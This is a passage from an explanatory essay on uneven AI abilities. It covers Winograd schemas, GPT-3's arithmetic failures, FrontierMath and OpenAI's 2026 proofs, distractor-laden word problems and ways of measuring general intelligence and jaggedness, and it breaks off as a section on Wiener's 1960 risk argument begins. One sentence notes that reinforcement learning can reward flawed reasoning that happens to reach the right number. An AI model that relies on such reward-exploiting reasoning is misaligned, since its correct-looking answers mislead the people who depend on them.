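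Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, and their co-authors called its defeat "sobering". They had expected that any program able to solve the schemas would have common-sense knowledge and could reason with it. They now thought they had been wrong, because a program may solve a problem by a different method from the one people use. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence.

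Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 by Elazar and others, who blamed the high scores on lenient marking, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. One example of lenient marking is scoring the two sentences in each pair separately. A model that gets 90 percent of sentences right, with each mistake in a different pair, has solved only 80 percent of the pairs. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

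The schemas test only part of what readers do with pronouns, because both possible referents always appear in the text. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" means the hospital staff, who aren't mentioned in the sentence.

Elazar's group tested only fine-tuned models, so its results apply less directly to GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers found some of the schemas in GPT-3's training text but estimated that this had little effect on the score. GPT-3 did much worse on Winogrande, a harder collection of the same kind, where its best score was 77.7 percent and people scored 94 percent. Language models had made real progress on pronouns since the 2016 contest, but a score of about 90 percent on the original schemas overstated their reliability.

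### GPT-3's prose and GPT-3's sums

To test GPT-3's writing, OpenAI's researchers gave it the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories and had it write the articles. About 80 Americans judged whether articles of around 200 words came from a person or a machine. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Readers correctly identified articles from a deliberately bad model 86 percent of the time, so inattention does not explain the result. The test measured fluency rather than accuracy, because GPT-3 had no access to the events and made up the details.

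GPT-3's reading was uneven. It scored 85 on a test of conversational question answering, within three points of the human score. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance.

The researchers also tested it on ten kinds of arithmetic problems, with 2,000 of each kind, worded as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The table shows its scores when the prompt, the text a user gives a model, included 50 solved examples.

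| Task | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 48 + 76 | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 34 − 53 | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 556 + 497 | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 509 − 488 | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 9,923 + 617 | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 65,360 + 16,204 | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 24 × 42 | 29.2% |
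| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

ENIAC could multiply ten-digit numbers in 1946. Seventy-four years later, GPT-3 got most products of two-digit numbers wrong.

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. This mistake at least suggests that it had learned part of the method for adding in columns.

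### How exact hardware produces wrong sums

To produce one token, the processors running GPT-3 reliably did roughly one multiplication for each of its 175 billion weights. But when a user asked for "24 times 42", the model took in the digits as text and predicted the answer in the same way as the next word of a news story. It did not have the processor multiply the two numbers directly.

Tokens were one source of difficulty. GPT-3's software split text into tokens, which were common strings of characters that averaged about 0.7 of a word. It might have split 65360 into 653 and 60, and 16204 into 16 and 204, so the digits no longer lined up by place value. Tokens also hide the letters in words. GPT-3 could reverse the spelling of fewer than one word in 200, and later models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

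The model also did the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token was to predict. A person spends longer on a longer sum and works from the right:

- Ones: 0 + 4 = 4
- Tens: 6 + 0 = 6
- Hundreds: 3 + 2 = 5
- Thousands: 5 + 6 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1
- Ten-thousands: 6 + 1 + 1 = 8

The answer is 81,564. A model that answers at once has to write the 8 first, so it must already have computed the carry inside its layers. If it misses the carry, it writes 71,564. Some carries run the whole length of a number. The sum of 44,444 and 55,555 is 99,999, but adding 1 to the second number changes every digit and gives 100,000.

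GPT-3's training data also contained few long sums. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, and a large collection of web pages could include most of them. For two numbers below 100,000 there are 10 billion, so the model had to apply a general method to sums it had not been trained on. GPT-3's scores fit all of these explanations and do not show how much each one contributed.

### Written steps, calculators and checked answers

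The simplest fix was to have the model write out intermediate steps, which can be done without changing the network. If the model writes the five column additions before the answer, each step involves only a few single digits, and the carry is in the text for it to use. The model also does more computation, because it runs through all its layers again for every extra token.

Developers also let models use a calculator or run code. The model writes 65360 + 16204 as a line of a program, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the text. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model can still misread the question and send the calculator the wrong sum. STUDENT and the Todai Robot's mathematics program also separated interpreting the question from calculating the answer.

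The third repair was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for successful attempts. A developer takes a problem with a known answer and has the model write, say, eight solutions. If two of them reach the right answer, training makes those two sequences of tokens more probable, and the next eight attempts may include three successes. AlphaGo had improved in a similar way from the results of its own games. The method can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, as STUDENT's did in the problem about New York and Boston. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may also make a model's abilities more uneven, because it improves performance on specific goals.

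Language models improved quickly at school mathematics. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent on a set of word problems from OpenAI in 2021, while the company's model scored 55 percent. By 2023, OpenAI's best model solved the set easily and scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics on the SAT, the American college entrance test, but it solved just 23 percent of the hardest problems on a test drawn from high-school competitions. In 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and by the end of that year its best model scored 95 percent on the competition test. Developers were improving several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from these scores which change helped most.

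### Research mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test models. In fourteen months, models went from solving almost none of the hardest group, Tier 4, to solving almost all of it.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% | Original |
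| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | About 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The others come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

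Epoch introduced the corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The errors made the early scores too low, but not by enough to explain the rise. Even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent.

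Another reason for caution is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In December 2024 the company claimed that its o3 model scored more than 25 percent. Epoch later measured about 10 percent, although both the model and the set of problems may have changed in between. But Anthropic, whose model scored 88 percent, competes with OpenAI, so ownership probably doesn't explain most of the progress.

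OpenAI has since turned to problems that nobody had solved. It tried a single unreleased model on about 4,000 of them and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts, three of which have been withdrawn. The model used an average of three hours' computing per solution, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. Many of the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

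Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the announcement describes. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a solution.

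The same issue came up with another prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists approved the proof on 10 November. The proof covers only the first part of the problem, and the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, guesses the second part is still far off, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

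The committee describes its review in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a statement dated 25 November. OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Peter Woit of Columbia University had already objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. The tests support OpenAI's claim that the proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, but they do not settle whether the proof meets the terms of the prize.

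Translating between ordinary and formal statements was also the weak point of STUDENT and the Todai Robot. Today's models are far better at it, but translation errors are still much harder to detect automatically than algebra errors.

### Five small kiwis

Researchers at Apple tested whether models could ignore a detail that has no effect on the answer. In the example Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The model has to work out how many kiwis he has.

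The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. A solver that assumes every number must be used will subtract the five small ones and get 185. According to Mitchell, the Apple researchers found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

Jia and Liang had found the same weakness in 2017, when one irrelevant sentence led a program to name the wrong quarterback. Models may make the kiwi errors because nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model can learn to use them all and still score well in training. The arithmetic and vocabulary are simple, but the solver has to picture the kiwis to see that a small one still counts.

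The Apple results are evidence about the models of 2025 and earlier. FrontierMath scores do not show whether the models of 2026 still get easy problems wrong when an irrelevant clause is added, because they measure how often a model solves hard problems. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that strange failures have persisted as the systems improved, but her example of this kind of failure is the same Apple experiment. A fair test of current models would use new problems, because the kiwi question is now famous enough to appear in their training text.

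### Which explanations the reversal supports

Computers following rules written by programmers added perfectly but read badly, whereas networks that learned from text wrote fluently before they could add long numbers. How hard a task is for a machine therefore depends on how people build the machine, so explaining the early gap requires considering the methods as well as the tasks.

These developments give the most support to the explanation that AI advances where success can be checked. Next-word prediction provided an automatic test of language that could score billions of guesses, and models got better at reading. They improved quickly at mathematics once developers could reward correct answers automatically. The explanation also helps explain GPT-3's poor arithmetic, since long sums are rare in ordinary text and next-word prediction therefore seldom tested long addition.

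The reversal also supports the view that ambiguity was a problem because programs had no good way to score competing interpretations. A language model can score them, for example by rating seeing a boy using a telescope as much more probable than seeing him using a dog.

OpenAI's comparison of models that shared a design but differed in size provides the best evidence on computing power. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right about half the time, while the full GPT-3 got them all right. Readers correctly identified the smallest model's news articles as machine-written 76 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the largest. Papert was therefore right that much bigger machines could change the result, although they needed a method that could use the extra capacity.

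The evidence on missing knowledge is mixed. Models that learn from text pick up many everyday facts and read far better than programs that lack them, as Bar-Hillel and Lenat would have expected. But Lenat was wrong to think that people had to write the facts down before a program could learn by reading. The Winograd results also make it hard to say how much knowledge good reading needs, because a model may choose the right noun without being able to use the relevant fact elsewhere.

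Language models support a narrow version of Dreyfus's idea of tacit skill, since they learned from examples what nobody had managed to state as rules. They became fluent without a body or human needs, but the kiwi errors suggest he may still have been right to doubt that such a network would generalise as people do.

The evolutionary explanation is weakest when applied to language. By 2022 models could resolve most of Winograd's pronouns, while Kocijan and colleagues still described robots as "extremely limited" in their understanding of the world around them. Language had improved before perception and movement, which are much older skills. Written arithmetic is a recent human invention, so it should have been easy for GPT-3 if recent skills were generally easy for machines.

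These conclusions are uncertain because developers of language models increased the data, the computing power and the number of automatically scored guesses at the same time. OpenAI's comparison of models of different sizes isolates one of these factors, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment for everyday knowledge.

### Performance and understanding

The scores measure how often models pick the right noun, the right sum or a valid proof. Whether the models understand what they read is a separate dispute.

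Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argues that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world. Information about what grades are for and how students feel about them, for instance, helps in predicting how the sentence about the professor ends. Training rewards better predictions, so it should also reward a better internal model of such things. In a 2023 interview quoted in The Yale Review, Sutskever said that a network learns "more and more aspects of the world" in this way. The argument's weak point is that understanding could help with prediction without being required for it. The programs that Jia and Liang tested had scored well by matching words, and a language model might also make many of its predictions by simpler methods.

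Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Today's chatbots are a poor test of this claim because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers and on automatically checked solutions, and many can run code. Their success in mathematics therefore does not refute LeCun and Browning, nor do their mistakes prove that language was the wrong place to start.

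Mitchell accepts that text contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social world. She argues that people learn differently because they have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do. She takes the models' bizarre errors as evidence that their internal models of the world, if they have any, "are not like ours". This is a good argument that models differ from people but a weaker one that they understand nothing, since a system might represent some aspects of the world accurately in an unfamiliar form.

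Sutskever agrees with part of her diagnosis, saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this a fundamental problem. The two disagree mainly about whether a system that generalises so unreliably can still count as understanding the world. Testers can measure the unreliability without resolving that question. They can check whether a model still answers correctly when a question is reworded, when an irrelevant clause is added, or when it is asked to explain its answer.

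## Judging general intelligence from uneven abilities, 1957–2026

Judging whether a program is generally intelligent is harder than scoring it on one task, because the judgement has to cover tasks the program hasn't been tested on. In 1957, two of AI's founders made such a judgement based on theorem proving, checkers and a few other tasks, and attached dates to it.

### The forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His audience used mathematics to improve business decisions such as production schedules. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and a journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

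In the speech, Simon divided problems into two kinds. People can state a well-structured problem in numbers and solve it by a known method. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has an ill-structured problem, because he "is searching for words, not numbers". Simon said that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, according to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He told the audience that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

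He made four forecasts for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

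The chess forecast had the clearest test, and it came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The mathematical forecast took almost sixty years longer than Simon expected, if OpenAI's 2026 proofs were the first to fulfill it.

Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, Logic Theorist proved theorems, and Samuel's program played checkers. One computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, and another composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. The list described the field as a whole, so adding a motor designer to it did not make any single machine more general.

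Chess had a special place in this reasoning. Newell and Simon, in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, put this down to its reputation in the West as "a pure contest of intellect". With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they took chess to lie near the core of human intellect, so they expected a successful chess machine to reveal a great deal about thinking. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who play excellent chess are good at thinking in general.
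2. A machine will one day play excellent chess.
3. That machine will therefore be good at thinking in general.

The conclusion follows only if skills that go together in people also go together in machines. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, rejected this assumption for chess. Playing it "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", he wrote in a passage quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. He also thought that chess programs had only some of the abilities of human players and relied on the limited number of moves available at each turn, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. A program that did this could become champion without a human champion's other abilities.

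### Why abilities go together in people

The hidden premise is reasonable for people, because psychologists have found for more than a century that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Suppose a psychologist gives a large group of adults tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank people in perfect step, and 0 would mean that the scores are unrelated. The results are:

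| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.42 |

Factor analysis is a way to find out whether one hidden quantity could produce all three correlations. If it does, each correlation equals the product of two "loadings", where a test's loading is its own correlation with the hidden quantity. The loading for vocabulary then satisfies

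loading² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

so it is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring the loadings shows that the hidden quantity accounts for 64, 49 and 36 percent of the differences between people on the three tests, or about half on average. Psychologists call this quantity the g factor, for general intelligence. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes the leading theory, named Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

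The correlations do not prove that g is a single thing in the brain. Charles Spearman, who proposed g in 1904, soon faced an objection from another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, and their correlation will be

shared abilities / √(abilities in test 1 × abilities in test 2) = 25 / 50 = 0.5

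Every pair of tests would then correlate, even though no single ability underlies them all. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the modern dispute about general intelligence back to Spearman and Thomson and finds little agreement since.

Neither account gives a reason to expect the same correlations in machines. People have brains with the same basic design and most of them go to school, so a large vocabulary and quick arithmetic can have common causes. Samuel's checkers program and Baseball, a question-answering program from about 1960, shared no relevant parts, so the number of shared abilities in Thomson's formula would be 0, which would make the correlation 0 as well.

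Nearly everyone who takes up chess can already talk, recognise objects and follow an explanation of the rules. A chess master can read a newspaper because of this ordinary upbringing, with little help from chess. Programmers built Deep Blue to play chess without giving it the abilities that people acquire growing up.

### Common factors in language models

Language models support the premise better, because one network does all the tasks. Researchers have applied factor analysis to the scores of many such models and found a large common factor there too, so a model that scores higher than others on one test usually does so on other tests.

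Scores on most tests probably rise together because newer models generally have more data, more computing power and better training than older ones. A new model that does unusually well on tests of history and law will therefore probably also do well on a biology test that it hasn't been given yet.

It does not allow a comparison with people. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentages of adults that each model outperforms:

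| Model | Reading | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 |
| B | 75 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 15 |

Reading and planning are perfectly correlated across the models, and one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet the best model plans worse than 85 percent of adults. Models can therefore share a strong common factor even when each one has very uneven abilities. Someone who knew only that model C reads better than most people, and assumed that it also plans better than most people, would repeat the mistake made in 1957.

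The factor also leaves many differences unexplained. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that many researchers treat as an intelligence test, with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not necessarily get higher ratings.

### The AI effect

Simon expected too much from success on a few tasks. Other people have made the opposite error, known as the AI effect, and stopped counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with defining AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet", and the historian Pamela McCorduck called the pattern an "odd paradox". Besides chess, it has affected how people see programs that read printed letters or recognize speech, which many now think of as ordinary software.

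One explanation is that people want to see humans as special. Another is that they have learned something about the test. Suppose a tester in 1957 thinks a generally intelligent machine would have a 50 percent chance of becoming chess champion and a narrow machine would have a 1 percent chance. A win would favour general intelligence by 50 to 1. After 1997 the tester knows that a narrow machine with enough chips can win and raises the narrow machine's chance to 50 percent, so a win no longer favours general intelligence over narrow ability.

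This tester can reasonably stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue still played chess as well as people had thought, and its victory was progress at chess.

Anyone can make this kind of revision after every success, and then no result could ever count. *A Definition of AGI* calls AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" for this reason. One safeguard is to state beforehand which result would count and what else it should allow us to predict. Simon at least named his tasks and his deadline. Setting a standard in advance doesn't always settle the matter, though. The organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge fixed a pass mark of 90 percent, but after models reached it, they decided that the test showed less than they had hoped.

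A single task is a poor basis for either verdict. Newell distinguished the tasks AI systems can do from the "physiology of intelligent systems", his term for the functions any such system needs, including recognition, representation and acquiring knowledge. Several recent measures are meant to test such functions and give a result for each.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and cover ten domains worth 10 points each, so an AGI would score 100.

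| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
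| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the gist of an earlier story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly with full comprehension | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 did better at reading and writing than at mathematics, as one would expect of a system trained on text. GPT-5 got full marks in both. By this measure, the old gap between calculation and language had closed by 2025, and the largest gap was between those two abilities and the ability to store new memories.

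A system earns full marks in a domain by matching a well-educated adult and gets nothing extra for being far better, which limits how much one superhuman ability can raise the total. Arithmetic is worth only 2 points, plus part of the speed score for doing it fast, so a pocket calculator would score very low. The score also leaves out physical skills such as handling objects, and it is not meant to forecast which jobs machines could take over.

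### How far a strength can offset a weakness

Adding up points assumes that a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati objects to this, arguing that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. He proposes a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lower values of p penalise weak scores even more, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score counts.

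Take two invented systems with scores in three domains. One has 100, 90 and 5, and the other has 65 in each.

| Kind of mean | Scores 100, 90, 5 | Scores 65, 65, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 65 | 65 |
| p = 0.5 | 52 | 65 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 36 | 65 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 14 | 65 |
| Lowest score only | 5 | 65 |

The uneven system's scores of 100, 90 and 5 have a geometric mean of about 36, the cube root of their product, 45,000. For the even system, all the means are equal, so a difference between the means is a sign of unevenness.

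Fourati applied this to the two GPT models, using an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16, and GPT-4's was 0. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 gave 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

The figure of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, which would make the geometric mean 0 because the scores are multiplied together, so he replaced zeros with a millionth of the full score. With the ten scores in the table above, this gives a geometric mean of about 15. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between the two, so the geometric mean shows that GPT-5 had a very weak domain but is a poor measure of its overall level.

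He also considered a system with 30 percent of full marks for storing memories and GPT-5's scores for everything else. The ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from about 15 to 54.

As further support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's combined figure of 24 is close to its scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. But percentages on two different scales can be close by chance. Slightly easier puzzles would have raised the scores and removed the match without any change in GPT-5.

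Whether strengths can offset weaknesses depends on the task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* gives an example of each case. Someone who forgets appointments can compensate by planning carefully, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning cannot drive a car without learning the actions involved. An ordinary average suits the first case and the lowest score suits the second, so no single value of p will be right for general intelligence as a whole.

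### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues measure unevenness separately from overall ability. They express each of a system's scores as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to between −3 and 3, so that one enormous advantage doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the system's own z-scores. For N tasks with average z-score m, it is

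J = √(((z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N)

The worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two tests. On a 15-problem mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20. Its z-score is 6.96/3.5, or 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41 percent, for a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average about 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so the index is 1.50. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and the index falls to 0.91.

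Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method, and two tasks can show very little. With two z-scores, the index is always half the difference between them, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 means only that the model improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics. The model could have become more uneven across hundreds of other tasks.

The two human averages also come from different groups, expert competitors for mathematics and ordinary adults for the puzzles. Most adults would solve few of the competition problems, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score were compared with theirs, it would probably reach the upper limit of 3. The index would then be (3 + 1.02)/2, or 2.01, with no change in the model.

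A system that is equally bad at everything scores 0 on the index, so a low score isn't necessarily a good sign. The index is also a poor guide to how many things a system can do. On a hypothetical test of ten tasks, one of them chess, Deep Blue might get 3 for chess and −3 for everything else. Its average would be −2.4 and its index 1.8, not much above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though Gemini can at least attempt most tasks that people can describe in words. The separate z-scores would show this difference clearly, and Morris and colleagues recommend reporting them as well. They add that a system could be "human-level on average" and still have a profile unlike any person's.

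### Language and planning in six systems

*Using profiles of cognitive capability*, by Jonathan Prunty of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, tries to estimate the abilities behind test scores. It compares this to the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height. It is less useful to know that she has cleared 85 percent of her jumps, because the bar may have been low.

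They found the height of each bar and then the abilities of each system in three steps:

1. Two language models rated about 19,500 test questions for how much of each ability they required, on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Six systems from Google and OpenAI attempted the questions.
3. A statistical model estimated each system's abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

In simplified form, for a question that requires only one ability, the statistical model assumes that

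probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

A system with an ability of 4 would have an 88 percent chance of correctly answering a question with a demand of 2, and a 50 percent chance if the demand were 4. Most questions require several abilities, and for these the model gives extra weight to the one in which the system falls furthest short.

| Ability | Average estimate for the six systems | Correct answers on questions that require it |
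|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining information and controlling attention to it | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Language ranks near the top and action planning near the bottom, but the systems' scores on questions requiring each differed by only 1.5 percentage points. This is partly because the two sets of questions were mostly the same. Every question required some language, and 94 percent also required some planning. The large gap in the estimates therefore comes from the ratings and the statistical model.

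The ratings make it hard to tell whether the systems were better at language than at planning. The paper acknowledges that a demand of 3 for language and a demand of 3 for planning may not be equally difficult. Also, 97 percent of the questions required only level 1 or 2 in language, so few were hard enough to show where the systems' reading failed.

The finding that all six systems have similar profiles is more reliable, because any fault in the scales would affect them all in the same way. It also fits the large common factor in models' scores, since systems with the same pattern of strengths can still differ in overall level. But the pattern can change, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, had an estimated score of 4.25 for planning, while the next best system had 2.37.

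### Objections to the measures

All these measures use people as the standard, so they may leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems probably have some of these, and that some human abilities may not matter for machines. A test designed for one adult does not measure a system's ability to compare ten thousand contracts in an afternoon. Jaggedness also depends on the standard. With GPT-5 as the baseline, people would look jagged, because they remember last week's conversations but cannot recite the main facts of every school subject.

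Familiar human tests can also mislead. Prunty and colleagues point out that many are short and have probably appeared in the text that language models learn from. A model may then give the expected answers without having the ability the test measures in people.

Researchers who agree to judge AI by human abilities still choose different lists of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* has ten domains, with separate domains for mathematics and for reading and writing. Burnell and colleagues also use ten categories, but neither subject is among them. Their list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). A system that calculated perfectly but could not read would have an obvious gap in the first profile, but the second would spread that gap over several categories. Chess appears in neither list, though Newell and Simon would surely have included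 it if they had drawn one up in 1957.

The number of categories also matters. When Fourati took geometric means within the ten domains, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 percent to 19 percent because the model failed completely at one small part, adapting to feedback. Its score for hearing fell from 60 percent to nearly 0. Almost any system, and probably almost any person, will have a zero somewhere if the tester divides abilities finely enough.

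Dhar and colleagues would measure only generality, meaning how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks. They reject the idea of a fixed list of important tasks and the idea that one hidden quantity called intelligence explains the scores. They also argue that an average score is not enough to measure generality. Suppose four groups of tasks have difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4. System A completes every task in the two easier groups and none in the others, while system B completes half the tasks in each group. Both average 50 percent, but only A's failures can be predicted from the difficulty of the tasks.

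To capture this, they define a system's generality as 1 divided by the spread of its successes over the levels of difficulty. In a version of their formula adapted to these four groups, A's generality is 1.41 and B's is 0.63, which matches the intuition that A is more dependable. But a system that did every task would have a generality of only 0.45, because its successes would be spread over all four levels. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems with similar averages.

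Their approach also depends on a choice of tasks. They define generality over an "environment" of tasks that each have some probability of coming up, and somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how likely each one is. A publisher and a warehouse would choose differently, and both could be right about their own needs.

Tools can also hide a weakness. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing new memories, but a developer could have it write notes to a file after each conversation and read them before the next. It might then remember that a user is allergic to nuts. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its tools and giving people the same access to outside help. *A Definition of AGI* aims to test each ability by itself, so that a system can't score by substituting another ability.

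Testing the whole system better predicts how it will do the jobs it was built for, but testing the ability without the tool is more informative about new situations, where the tool may not help. Notes, for example, work well for remembering an allergy, which fits into a sentence, but would work less well for a skill that nobody can put into words.

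## Judging risk from uneven abilities, 1960–2026

By 1959, Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than Samuel himself, though it could not read a sentence. This worried Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He explained why in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May, and Samuel replied there in September. They disagreed about whether a machine that is very good at one task can be dangerous when it has no information about the task's purpose.

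### The dispute in *Science*

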